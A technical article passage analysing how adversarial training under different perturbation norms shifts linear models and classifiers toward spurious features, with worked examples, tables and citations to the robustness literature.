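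Because the loss is convex, if no small step away from zero reduces it, no large step does either. In the example, E[XY] = (1, 0.8) has length 1.28 and E|Y| is 0.80, so the cutoff is 1.60. At and above the cutoff, the spurious share is 0/0, which is undefined. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for a finite dataset, with sums over the training examples in place of the expectations.

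The derivation also shows that the weights are proportional to E[XY] just below the cutoff where they vanish. Each feature's weight is then set by its own covariance with the label alone, regardless of whether the feature determines the label or merely accompanies it. In the example, the spurious feature's share of the weight approaches 0.64/1.64, or 39%.

Ordinary ridge regression has no such cutoff, because its weights reach zero only as λ goes to infinity. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) compared the two methods on data from 442 diabetes patients, using ten measurements to predict how far the disease progressed in a year. The ridge weights decayed slowly as the penalty increased, while under ℓ2 adversarial training all ten weights collapsed to zero at a budget of about 0.3. The weights otherwise followed much the same paths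 under both methods. This fits the ridge form, where raising the budget raises λ, which becomes infinite at a finite budget.

### Five features instead of two

Moayeri and colleagues studied the effect of the budget in a somewhat richer simulation, with two core features and three spurious ones. They start from five independent standard normal variables, Z₁ to Z₅, and mix them:

- The core features are Z₁ + ½Z₂ and ½Z₁ + Z₂.
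- Each spurious feature is η(Z₁ + Z₂) plus one of the remaining variables, Z₃, Z₄ or Z₅, which belongs to that feature alone.

They then rescale every feature to variance 1. The label is the sum of the core features plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between the two core features is 0.8, and the parameter η controls how strongly the spurious features correlate with them. The correlation between a core and a spurious feature is 0.32 for η = 0.25, 0.55 for η = 0.5, and 0.77 for η = 1.

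In experiments that minimized the worst-case loss at each perturbation budget ε, the share of weight on spurious features rose with ε under ℓ2 attacks and levelled off at large budgets. In further runs, adding more spurious features also raised this share.

The ridge form reproduces this pattern. With η = 0.5, the share is about 8% at ε = 1 and 25% at ε = 1.5, and it approaches 36% as ε nears the cutoff at 2.09. The corresponding limits are 16% for η = 0.25 and 53% for η = 1. Past the cutoff, the weights should be zero, so any share computed from an optimizer's output reflects only numerical error.

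At ε = 1, the spurious share of the weight is only a third of the 24% in the two-feature game. The correlation with the spurious features is weaker here, and each core feature has a core partner, correlated with it at 0.8, that can take some of the weight. A model under attack needs redundancy, and in this design core features provide some of it. How far a real classifier shifts toward backgrounds should likewise depend on how many separate core cues the object offers, though that number is harder to determine from a photograph than from a covariance matrix.

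### What the shift costs when the correlation breaks

Comparing the two-feature model with a core-only model trained under the same attack gives a fair measure of the harm from using the background. At ε = 1, the core-only model has a clean error of about 0.30 regardless of the background. The two-feature model has a clean error of 0.16 when the background correlation holds and 0.38 when it doesn't.

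So even without an attack, using the spurious feature lowers the model's error in the training environment, because the attack has shrunk the core weight and the background recovers part of the lost signal. In a new environment, the two-feature model still does better than the core-only model on clean data as long as the correlation is above roughly 0.32. If the correlation reverses to −0.8, the two-feature model's error reaches 0.60, twice that of the core-only model.

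Losing the correlation also makes the two-feature model less robust to attack. While the correlation holds, the model's loss under the worst attack is 0.74, compared with 0.92 for the core-only model. When the correlation disappears, the two-feature model's loss rises to 1.14, which is worse than the 1.01 from always predicting zero, while the core-only model's loss stays at 0.92.

The penalty for a broken correlation rises with the budget to a maximum of about 0.23 near ε = 1.1, then shrinks along with the weights. It is the difference between the last two columns of the table, which equals 2ρb(1 − a) for core weight a and spurious weight b. The penalty is small for a model trained against a very strong attack, mainly because the model's accuracy is already low when the correlation holds.

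Moayeri and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the five-feature design with η = 0.25. They trained one model on the core features alone and another on all five, then added random normal noise to the mixing coefficients of the spurious features in the test data. On unchanged data, neither model consistently had the lower loss. As the noise grew, performance consistently fell more for the model trained on all five features.

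That last result was close to certain in advance. The label and the core features don't change, so the core-only model cannot be affected. For the other model, noise with standard deviation σ_Q in each of the five coefficients increases the clean error, averaged over draws, by 5σ_Q² times the sum of the squared spurious weights, so any spurious weight produces a loss. The noise also has mean zero, so it randomly changes the correlations and makes the spurious features more variable, but doesn't remove the correlations on average. The simulation illustrates well what spurious weight does under a shift, but it is weak evidence about how large the harm is. The ridge form gives a sum of squared spurious weights of only about 0.015 at ε = 1 in this design, so noise with σ_Q = 0.5 would add about 0.02 to a clean error of 0.08.

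### Strategy or shrinkage?

Moayeri and colleagues describe the shift as a response to an opponent, but the ridge form suggests that it can also be explained without one. Dividing weight between correlated features shortens the weight vector, which lowers the squared penalty. Ridge regression spreads weight in the same way on data that nobody has attacked.

Random noise can produce the same weights as an attack. If independent noise of variance λ is added to each feature, the covariance matrix of the features becomes Σ + λI, their covariances with the label stay the same, and least squares returns exactly the ridge weights. With noise of variance 0.82 on both the body and the background, ordinary training would give weights of (0.44, 0.25), the equilibrium weights at ε = 1.

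Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, examined this shrinkage without an attacker. They measure reliance on spurious features by replacing the core part of an input with an unrelated one and checking how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label. For example, a model for recognising boats is given a truck on the boat's blue background. In the two-feature game, their measure equals 0.8 times the spurious weight. They show that ridge regression with λ = 0 has no such reliance on average, given more examples than features, and that the reliance first grows with λ, then vanishes when λ is very large. The spurious weight in the table rises and falls in the same way.

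They also prove that the λ with the lowest error on test data from the same distribution as the training data lies in the range where reliance on spurious features is still growing, provided there is enough data for the number of features and the core features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Tuning the penalty only for accuracy will therefore leave some weight on spurious features.

Bombari and Mondelli also analyse a simplified wide network with a fixed random first layer, and prove that it behaves like ridge regression with a positive λ even when trained without a penalty. When they trained a small two-layer network with almost no penalty on coloured digits, and on photographs of boats and trucks, it also relied on the spurious feature. If larger networks behave similarly, ordinary training already puts the model some way down the table, and adversarial training moves it further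 down. Depending on where the model starts, the spurious weight could then fall while its share rises.

The shrinkage interpretation explains the direction of the weights, both why they spread and why a more strongly correlated background receives more weight, but it doesn't explain where λ comes from. With unlimited clean data and no attack, the best λ is zero. The penalty is positive because of the attacker, and the game between attacker and model determines its size.

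A ridge model with λ = 0.82 and a model trained against an attack with ε = 1 are the same model, so no test on the finished model can separate the two readings. They differ in what happens when the data change. Suppose the standard deviation of the label noise rises from 0.1 to 1. With unlimited data, a ridge model with a fixed λ keeps the same weights, because its formula contains only Σ and θ_opt. At a fixed budget of ε = 0.5, however, the equilibrium λ rises from about 0.11 to 1.0, and the spurious share rises from 3% to 26%. This happens because a push of a given size increases the squared error more when the error is already large, so noisier labels strengthen the penalty on long weight vectors.

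The penalty is the squared Euclidean length of the weights because the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. This choice of norm is why the penalty favors many small weights over one large weight.

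## How does the way the budget is measured change the result?

Suppose a model has weight a on the body and adds a small weight b on the background. Because the attack has shrunk a below 1, the clean error still contains (1 − a)X_c, and the background predicts part of that. Adding b therefore reduces the squared clean error by 2ρ(1 − a)b − b², which is roughly proportional to b when b is small. The drawback is that the dual norm of the weights also increases, by an amount that depends on how the budget is measured.

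- Under an ℓ1 budget the dual norm is the largest weight, so b costs nothing until it reaches a.
- Under an ℓ2 budget the dual norm is √(a² + b²), or about a + b²/(2a). With a = 0.47, a background weight of 0.05 adds only 0.003.
- Under an ℓ∞ budget the dual norm is a + b, so a background weight of 0.05 adds the full 0.05.

A small enough b therefore always helps under ℓ1 and ℓ2, but it may not help under ℓ∞. The table gives the best weights (core, spurious) in the two-feature game, the spurious share, and the cutoff beyond which every weight is zero.

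| Budget norm | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0.92, 0.07), 0.5% | (0.69, 0.25), 11% | (0.39, 0.39), 50% | 2.24 |
| ℓ2 | (0.92, 0.06), 0.4% | (0.80, 0.15), 3% | (0.44, 0.25), 24% | 1.60 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.97, 0), 0% | (0.93, 0), 0% | (0.47, 0), 0% | 1.25 |

Any change that fits an ℓ1 budget also fits an ℓ2 budget of the same size, and any change that fits the ℓ2 budget fits the ℓ∞ one. The ℓ1 attacker is therefore the weakest of the three, but training against it puts the most weight on the background. At ε = 1, the ℓ1-trained model has a clean error of 0.15 when the correlation holds and 0.53 when it disappears. The ℓ∞-trained model has an error of 0.30 in both cases.

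### ℓ1 budgets and the plateau

An ℓ1 attacker does best to put its whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. As long as b is smaller than a, that feature is the body, and the attacker leaves the background unchanged. The informal best-response argument applies most directly here. The background weight grows until it reaches either ρ(1 − a), beyond which it would raise the clean error, or a, beyond which it would increase the damage the attacker can do.

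In the two-feature game, the second limit applies from a budget of about 0.59 upward. The two weights are then equal and shrink together as the budget grows, so the share stays at 50% up to the cutoff. The attacker gains equally from either feature, and at equilibrium it has to split its budget. At ε = 1, it puts about three quarters on the body and one quarter on the background.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same plateau in larger versions of their simulation, with 4 or 10 core features and varying numbers of spurious ones. With m features, c of them core, the spurious share levelled off at (m − c)/m. They explain that a penalty on the largest weight encourages uniform weights. The cutoff calculation shows why the weights become exactly uniform. Just below the cutoff, the best direction for a small weight vector is the one that maximizes total covariance with the label for a given dual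 norm. When the dual norm is the largest weight, that direction gives every feature the same absolute weight, however strongly it correlates with the label. A weakly correlated feature reaches that common level only at a larger budget.

The plateau therefore equals the fraction of features that are spurious. Their five-feature design has three spurious features, so it levels off at 60%. If ten separate noisy measurements of the background replaced the single one in the two-feature game, the plateau would rise from 50% to 91%, even if the ten together contained no more information about the bird than the one they replaced. This share reflects how many features represent the background as well as how much the model depends on it.

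### ℓ∞ budgets and the lasso

Under an ℓ∞ budget, a unit of weight helps the attacker equally whichever feature it is on, so the model should put weight on the feature that reduces the clean error fastest. The rate of reduction is proportional to the feature's covariance with the current error. With no weight on the background, that covariance is 1 − a for the body and 0.8(1 − a) for the background. Weight on the body always reduces the error faster, so the background gets no weight at any budget.

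The same trade-off drives the lasso, a regression method that minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the weights:

E[(Y − θ·X)²] + λ‖θ‖₁

The lasso is popular because it produces sparse solutions, in which many weights are exactly zero. A ridge penalty barely increases when a weight first moves away from zero, but the lasso penalty increases at its full rate from the start. The lasso therefore keeps a feature's weight at zero unless increasing it would reduce the loss faster than it raises the penalty.

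For the game, the link follows from the loss formula. The worst-case loss depends on the weights only through the clean error σ and the dual norm, and it rises with both. Whatever the dual norm is at the optimum, no other weights with the same or a smaller norm can have a lower clean error. For an ℓ∞ attack, that makes the optimum a lasso solution for some λ. (The same argument gives the ridge form under ℓ2 and a penalty on the largest weight under ℓ1.)

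On a finite dataset, the match needs more conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues prove it for centred features and positive outputs, provided the weights are small enough that no prediction from the centred features exceeds its output. The errors then all have the same sign, so the absolute values in the loss can be removed. They also show that the match holds approximately for features distributed symmetrically around zero. On the diabetes data, they found that the two methods gave very similar weights as the penalty and the budget varied, and that both methods set some weights to exactly zero.

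### Why the attacker must alter a feature that the model ignores

Moayeri and colleagues explain the ℓ∞ result by noting that an attacker who is already shifting the core features can shift the spurious ones without using any more of the budget. The attacker also gains nothing by shifting the background when the model's weights are (0.47, 0). This is one of the ties described earlier, since every shift of the background does the same damage. But some choices, such as not shifting it at all, give the model a reason to use the background.

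To keep the equilibrium, the attacker has to make the background match the altered body. Write D for the shift it applies to the body, which is +ε or −ε depending on the sign of the error. The background is 0.8X_c plus independent noise. If the attacker shifts it by 0.8D, the altered background is

0.8X_c + noise + 0.8D = 0.8(X_c + D) + noise

which is just a noisy copy of the altered body. A model that already has the altered body learns nothing more from it, so a background weight of zero is a best response. A larger shift would also break the equilibrium. If the attacker moved the background by the full D, it would overshoot the altered body, and the model could use a negative weight to detect and partly undo the attack.

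*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* constructs its equilibrium for ℓ∞ attacks on a linear classifier in the same way. Its attacker shifts each non-robust feature by that feature's mean, which makes the feature's average the same in both classes, so using it doesn't help the classifier. The paper notes that the standard formula for the worst attack leaves a feature unaltered if its weight is zero. The attack this formula gives against the equilibrium model is therefore a worst case for that model, but it is not part of the equilibrium.

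### The scale of the spurious feature

The attacker can keep the background consistent with the body only if the necessary shift fits the budget ε. Recording the background in smaller units multiplies it by a factor s, so the matching shift becomes sρε, which exceeds ε when sρ > 1. The lasso gives the same threshold, because the scaled background's covariance with the error is sρ(1 − a), which exceeds the body's 1 − a when sρ > 1. With ρ = 0.8, the background gets weight only if s is above 1.25.

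Above the threshold, the best model may ignore the bird's body altogether. For s = 2, the best weights on the body and background are about (0.66, 0.08) at ε = 0.75 and (0, 0.25) at ε = 1. At ε = 1, the attacker can shift the body by a full standard deviation but the background by only half of one.

Moayeri and colleagues ran this experiment on their five-feature design, multiplying the spurious features by a range of factors under ℓ∞ attacks. The spurious share rose with both the factor and the budget. For their design, the threshold is 0.9 divided by the correlation between a core and a spurious feature, or about 2.85 for η = 0.25, 1.64 for η = 0.5 and 1.16 for η = 1. When they compared core-only and five-feature models under ℓ∞ attacks, they kept η at 0.25 and set the factor to 3, just above the threshold. At a factor of 1, the two models would have been identical.

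The spurious share is a poor measure of reliance when the features differ in scale. In the example with s = 2 and ε = 0.75, the share is under 2%. But the spurious feature has a weight of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 2, so a change of one standard deviation moves the prediction by about 0.17, a quarter as much as the same change in the body feature.

### A counterexample at equal scale

Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training with ℓ∞ attacks increases reliance on spurious features only when those features have a larger scale than the core ones. This holds in the two-feature game and in their simulations, but not in general.

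In an example with two independent core features, such as the shape of the bill and the shape of the feet, the label is their sum plus the usual noise. A single spurious feature, the amount of water, has a correlation of 0.6 with each core feature, and all three features have variance 1. To keep the water consistent with an altered bill and altered feet, the attacker would have to shift it by 0.6ε for each, or 1.2ε in total, which is over budget. The classifier therefore gives the water weight at every positive budget below the cutoff.

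| Budget ε (ℓ∞) | Weight on each core feature | Spurious weight | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.43 | 100% |

From a budget of about 0.75 up to the cutoff at 1.06, the model uses only the water. A unit of weight on the water gives the attacker the same gain as a unit on the bill, but it tracks both the bill and the feet instead of the bill alone. At ε = 0.8, the model's clean error is 1.16 while the correlations hold. If they disappear, the error rises to 2.20, worse than the 2.01 from always predicting zero.

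Ranking the norms by spurious share also gives the reverse order in this example. Just below the cutoff, the model weights all features equally under an ℓ1 budget, weights each in proportion to its covariance with the label under an ℓ2 budget, and puts all its weight on the feature with the largest covariance under an ℓ∞ budget. The spurious shares were 50%, 39% and 0% in the two-feature game, and are 33%, 42% and 100% with two independent core features. An ℓ∞ budget therefore favours the core features only when one of them carries the most signal per unit of change the attacker can make.

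Statisticians know the underlying criterion as the irrepresentable condition. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) states it as

‖Σ₂₁Σ₁₁⁻¹ sign(θ₁)‖∞ ≤ 1

where Σ₁₁ holds the covariances among the features with nonzero true weights (here the core ones), Σ₂₁ the covariances between the other features and these, and θ₁ the true core weights. In the terms of the game, each entry of the vector is the shift, as a multiple of ε, that keeps one spurious feature consistent with the altered core features. Without noise in the data, the condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select only features that belong in the model. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* proves a similar result for noisy samples.

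With k independent core features of equal weight, each with correlation r to the spurious one, the condition fails when kr > 1. For ten core features, a correlation of 0.11 is enough. Redundancy among the core features raises this threshold. In Moayeri and colleagues' design, the two core features have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and a spurious feature of equal scale gets weight only if its correlation with each of them exceeds 0.9, which requires η above about 2.1. With independent core features, the threshold would have been 0.5. The higher threshold gave their simulation little chance of revealing the exception.

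*Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows that the lasso's estimated weights can still converge to the true ones when the condition fails, even though the method cannot select the right set of features. But statisticians get this convergence by reducing the penalty as they collect more data. An attacker's budget doesn't shrink when the defender collects more photographs, so at a fixed ε the spurious weight remains.

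### Variable selection with finite data

Later work studies ℓ∞ training as a statistical method. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) starts from the ℓ1 penalty implicit in the objective and derives how quickly the prediction error falls as the amount of data grows. Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, ask whether the method identifies the features whose true weight is zero. They shrink the budget as the number of examples grows, and their models include linear and logistic regression.

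If the budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, ℓ∞ training has a positive probability of setting the weights of irrelevant features to exactly zero, even in the limit of large n. Training against attacks with an ℓp budget for 1 < p < ∞, including ℓ2, never has this effect in the limit. But Xie and Huo also prove that, however fast the budget shrinks, the probability that ℓ∞ training chooses the wrong set of features does not vanish as n grows.

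Their remedy first fits the model without an attack, then lets the attacker move each feature by an amount inversely proportional to the weight it received in that fit. A feature with almost no weight can then be moved so far that it becomes almost useless to the model. If the budget shrinks at a suitable rate as the amount of data grows, the probability of selecting the right features approaches 1. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and ten independent features, three of them relevant, the distance from the estimated to the true weights was 0.025, compared with 0.050 for plain ℓ∞ training with a 1/√n budget.

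The remedy would also remove the water in the counterexample, because ordinary regression gives the water a weight near zero. It would not help with a classifier that already uses the background after ordinary training, as the earlier bird classifier did, because the first step would then mark the background as a feature worth protecting.

### Concentration in deep networks

For each image, a deep network's gradient with respect to the input plays a role similar to that of a linear model's weight vector. Xie and Huo show that for any sufficiently smooth loss and a small budget ε, the average worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε times the average dual norm of this gradient. An ℓ∞ attack therefore penalises the gradient's ℓ1 norm, so one might expect the network to depend on fewer pixels.

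In *Inequality phenomenon in l∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats*, Duan, Chen and colleagues found that a few features dominate the predictions of ℓ∞-trained networks, and that they dominate more as ε grows. They measured this by mapping how much each pixel influences the output and computing the map's Gini coefficient, a measure economists use for income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if every pixel matters equally and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all the influence.

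In *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2023) report the coefficient for ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it was 0.530 after ordinary training and 0.666 after ℓ∞ training. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs, it rose from 0.544 to 0.933. The concentration was a weakness on the larger images, where the ℓ∞-trained network misclassified around 70% of images when random noise was added to the most influential pixels, and did worse than the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, it withstood such noise better than the ordinary network.

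Their proposed fix rewards the network during ℓ∞ training for having gradients that point in the same direction as those of an ordinary network. On ImageNet-100, the strongest version lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.933 to 0.694, while accuracy under attack fell from 33.3% to 31.2%. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient was about 2% of its value in the ordinary network with or without the fix. This fits the penalty that Xie and Huo derive, which depends on that norm and not on how many pixels contribute to it. The network can spread the same total over many more pixels with little loss of robustness, so most of the concentration seems to be a by-product of the training.

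These measurements compare ℓ∞ training with ordinary training, not with ℓ2 training, so they do not isolate the effect of the norm. They also do not distinguish object pixels from background pixels, so a network that relied on one bright patch of water would also have a high Gini coefficient.

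## Does the result hold for classifiers, and does training reach the equilibrium?

The model in the regression game predicts a number, but an image classifier picks a class, so the attacker gains only by changing which class it picks. For normally distributed data, the classification game still has an exact solution, and under an ℓ2 budget that solution has the same ridge form as in the regression game.

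### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose waterbirds (label y = +1) and landbirds (y = −1) are equally common. Within each class, the features x are jointly normal with mean yμ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The attacker can shift each input by a vector of norm at most ε, and the model's loss is the fraction of inputs it misclassifies.

One simple plan for the attacker is to choose a single vector z within the budget, then move every waterbird by −z and every landbird by +z. The class means move toward each other, from ±μ to ±(μ − z), and nothing else changes. The best response is a classical rule called Fisher's linear discriminant, which predicts the sign of w·x with

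w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z)

Its accuracy rises with √((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)), which measures how far apart the shifted means are relative to the spread of the data. The attacker therefore picks the value z* of z that minimizes this quantity.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proved that neither the attacker nor the classifier gains from a more elaborate strategy. If the attacker can move a waterbird and a landbird to the same point, any classifier gets at most one of them right. Pairing examples from the two classes in this way gives a lower bound on the error of every classifier, and the linear rule above attains it. So a deep network can't beat the linear classifier on such data, and any weight the linear classifier puts on the background isn't caused by the model being too simple. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust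 Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restated the result as the formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z*), which holds for any norm and any invertible covariance matrix.

The pair (w, z*) is also an equilibrium, because w is the best rule for the shifted classes and z* is the most damaging shift against w. When features are correlated, the attack changes which features the classifier should use, although Pinot and colleagues dismissed an equilibrium of this kind as trivial.

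To compare this with the regression example, let the body feature have mean 1 and the background mean 0.8. Within each class, both have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The background is then 0.8 times the body feature plus independent noise, so it carries no extra information about the label. Without an attack, the formula gives w = Σ⁻¹μ = (1, 0).

Under an ℓ2 budget the worst shift points in the same direction as the weights, so z* = λw for some positive λ. Substituting this into the formula gives

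w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ

Because μ = Σ(1, 0), this is the ridge form from the regression game. The classifier passes through the same ratios of background to body weight as the regression model, but at different budgets. The regression weights were (0.44, 0.25) at ε = 1, and the classifier reaches that ratio at about ε = 0.41.

A classifier's predictions depend only on the ratio of its weights, since doubling both leaves the sign of w·x unchanged. In the regression, the spurious weight peaked and then fell while the spurious share kept rising. Only the share matters for a classifier, and it rises until the cutoff at ε = ‖μ‖ ≈ 1.28, where the attacker can make the two classes coincide. The table compares the best classifier with one that uses only the body. In the last column, the background is −0.8 times the body feature plus the same noise.

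| Budget ε (ℓ2) | Spurious share | Accuracy under attack | Body-only accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Same, background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 78.3% | 77.3% | 83.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 83.4% | 79.4% |
| 1.0 | 36% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 74.4% |

At ε = 1, the attacker can move the average body feature of both classes to zero, so a body-only classifier can only guess. Using the background raises accuracy under attack to 58.3%. Without an attack, a body-only classifier would get 84.1% regardless of the background, so a reversed background lowers the attack-trained classifier's accuracy by nearly ten points.

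Correlated features don't always produce this shift. Bhagoji and colleagues show that if the attacker's budget has the same shape as the spread of the data, allowing larger changes in directions where the data vary more, the same classifier is optimal whatever the budget's size. In the example, that classifier is (1, 0). They attribute the shift to a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the geometry of the data. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) covers another exception, where the budget is ℓ2 and the class means differ along the direction in which the data vary least. The ridge formula then only rescales the weights, so the budget doesn't affect their ratio. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the background in the example gets no weight, as in the regression game.

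More training data would not remove the spurious weight. Dan and colleagues estimate the means and covariances from n examples, put the estimates into the formula, and prove that the resulting classifier's error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount of order d/n, where d is the number of features. So with more photographs, the classifier gets closer to the equilibrium weights, including the weight on the background.

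### Faint core features and strong backgrounds

In a different kind of example, the features are independent of each other within each class. Each then contributes its own evidence about the label, as the body and the background did in the earlier bird classifier, so ordinary training already uses both. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can treat every feature separately. It reduces each mean by ε, or to zero if the mean is smaller than that. Bhagoji and colleagues give this solution for features of variance 1, and with standard deviations σᵢ it becomes

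|wᵢ| = max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)/σᵢ²

with the sign of μᵢ. A feature's weight without an attack depends on how its mean compares with its own variance. Under attack, the mean must also be larger than ε, and dividing by a small variance no longer helps once the numerator is zero.

Suppose a core feature is faint but very reliable, with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, and a spurious feature is strong but noisy, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Without an attack, a classifier that uses only the core feature is 99.9% accurate, and one that uses only the spurious feature is 84.1% accurate.

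| Budget ε (ℓ∞) | Core weight | Spurious weight | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Same, spurious feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.8 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 95.7% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.75 | 81.6% | 99.4% | 79.7% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 75.8% | 84.1% | 15.9% |

Clean accuracy gives little warning of the switch. At ε = 0.25 it is still 99.4%, but the classifier already gets a fifth of the inputs wrong when the spurious feature reverses. At ε = 0.3 the attacker can erase the core feature, so the classifier uses only the spurious one, and it continues to do so until ε reaches 1. (The features differ in scale, so the raw spurious share is misleading here too: at ε = 0.2 it is under 1%.)

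In this example, the classifier relies on the spurious feature because its signal is larger than the attack budget, not because of redundancy. Dan and colleagues give a pair of distributions that shows the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose that one signal is a single feature with mean 6, another consists of 10,000 independent features with mean 0.06 each, and every feature has variance 1. Without an attack, the two signals are equally informative, because √10,000 × 0.06 = 6. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 lowers the single feature's mean to 5.94 and reduces the means of the other 10,000 to zero. If fine plumage texture were the spread-out signal and the colour of the water the concentrated one, the best robust classifier would use only the colour of the water.

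### An equilibrium that ignores non-robust features

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), proves a similar result without assuming normal distributions. Each feature can have any distribution with mean +μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, as long as the features are independent within each class. The classifier is linear, and the attacker can change each feature by up to ε (an ℓ∞ budget). Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·w·x), plus a ridge penalty. The hinge loss is zero for inputs that the classifier gets right by a margin of at least 1. The paper calls a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε.

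As we saw earlier, the game has an equilibrium in which the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by its mean. No equilibrium can use such a feature. Suppose one gave it a positive weight. The attacker must then shift the feature by the full ε against the label on every input where the worst attack leaves some loss. The feature's average contribution to the right answer on those inputs is at most μᵢ − ε, which is zero or negative. Setting its weight to zero therefore reduces the ridge penalty without increasing the average hinge loss, which contradicts the assumption that the classifier was at an equilibrium.

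All equilibria have the same classifier. The game is zero-sum, so pairing the attack from one equilibrium with the classifier from another gives the same loss as either equilibrium. Both classifiers therefore minimize the loss against that attack, and the ridge penalty makes the minimizer unique. The attacks may differ, because the hinge loss stays at zero under every permitted shift of an input that is far enough on the correct side of the boundary.

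Balcan and colleagues describe this equilibrium as provably robust. But for the faint core feature and strong background in the table, the equilibrium classifier also ignores the bird. At ε = 0.3 the core feature is non-robust and the background is robust, so the theorem guarantees zero weight on the core feature.

The paper's definition of robustness is also fairly narrow. According to its appendix, a feature can have the same mean in both classes and still distinguish them under attack if its distributions have very different shapes. Conversely, two means can be slightly more than 2ε apart even though a permitted perturbation can make the distributions nearly identical.

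### Why alternating best responses can cycle

An equilibrium predicts the outcome of adversarial training only if training reaches it. Balcan and colleagues model training as a series of full best responses. In each round the attacker finds the worst perturbations for the current classifier, and the classifier then fits the perturbed data completely.

Suppose a feature has mean 0.01 and the attacker's budget is 0.02. If the feature's weight is positive, the attacker moves the waterbirds' average from 0.01 to −0.01, and the landbirds' average equally far the other way. The feature now indicates the wrong class, so the refitted classifier gives it a negative weight (or at best zero). In the next round the attacker reverses direction and moves the waterbirds' average to 0.03. The feature looks three times as informative as in clean data, and its weight becomes positive again. Balcan and colleagues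 prove that a non-robust feature can never keep a weight of the same sign for two rounds in a row. They also prove that the weights never converge if there are enough weak features, the ridge penalty is large enough and the budget is more than twice each weak feature's mean.

In the synthetic test, one feature equals the true label 70% of the time and the wrong label otherwise. Another 2,000 features have mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01, and ε is 0.02. These data don't satisfy the conditions of the convergence theorem, so the test is evidence separate from the proof. After 50 rounds on 10,000 training examples, the classifier had 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Both results make sense if the classifier adds up the weak features, because their sum almost always points to the right label on clean data and to the wrong one under attack.

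They compared this with a direct method, which inserts the formula for the worst attack into the loss and minimizes

E[max(0, 1 − y·w·x + ε‖w‖₁)] + ridge penalty

This method provably gives zero weight to non-robust features when the features are independent. On the synthetic data, with and without the attack, it scored 70%, which is the accuracy of the one strong feature.

The other test used linear classifiers to separate 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 64/255. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80% for the direct method and 20% for alternating training. The weights changed almost three times as much from one round to the next under alternating training as under the direct method. At ε = 96/255, accuracy under attack was still about 50% for the direct method but zero for alternating training. At ε = 128/255, it was zero for both.

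Full best responses don't settle in the two-feature regression game either. Starting from the weights (1, 0) with an ℓ2 budget of 1, the background weight in successive rounds is 0, 0.64, −0.25, 0.55, −0.63, 0.52, −0.76 and 0.52. It doesn't approach its equilibrium value of 0.25 over these rounds.

### Why smaller steps help

In practice, adversarial training rarely fits one set of attacks completely. Mądry and colleagues' procedure computes a fresh attack for each batch and updates the model once. The MNIST test suggests that the number of updates matters. With one gradient step per round, alternating training and the direct method had similar accuracy under attack. Alternating training lost about ten points with two steps and almost twenty with three, and with five it did far worse than the direct method.

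The envelope theorem again explains why a small step against a unique worst attack lowers the worst-case loss, even though the attacker will readjust. A larger step goes wrong because the attack is out of date by the time the model finishes adapting to it. Mądry and colleagues justified their method with Danskin's theorem, a version of the envelope theorem.

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) proves that the choice of training procedure can greatly change how long a linear classifier takes to become robust to ℓ2 attacks. The paper assumes that some linear classifier can withstand the full attack on every training example. If the learner collects all the adversarial examples found so far and picks any classifier that gets them and the clean data right, the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with the number of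 features in the worst case. If the learner instead takes gradient steps on fresh attacks with logistic loss, the loss under the worst-case attack falls roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The number of steps needed to withstand the full attack budget ε is then polynomial in 1/(γ − ε), where γ is the largest distance that any linear classifier can keep between its boundary and the training examples.

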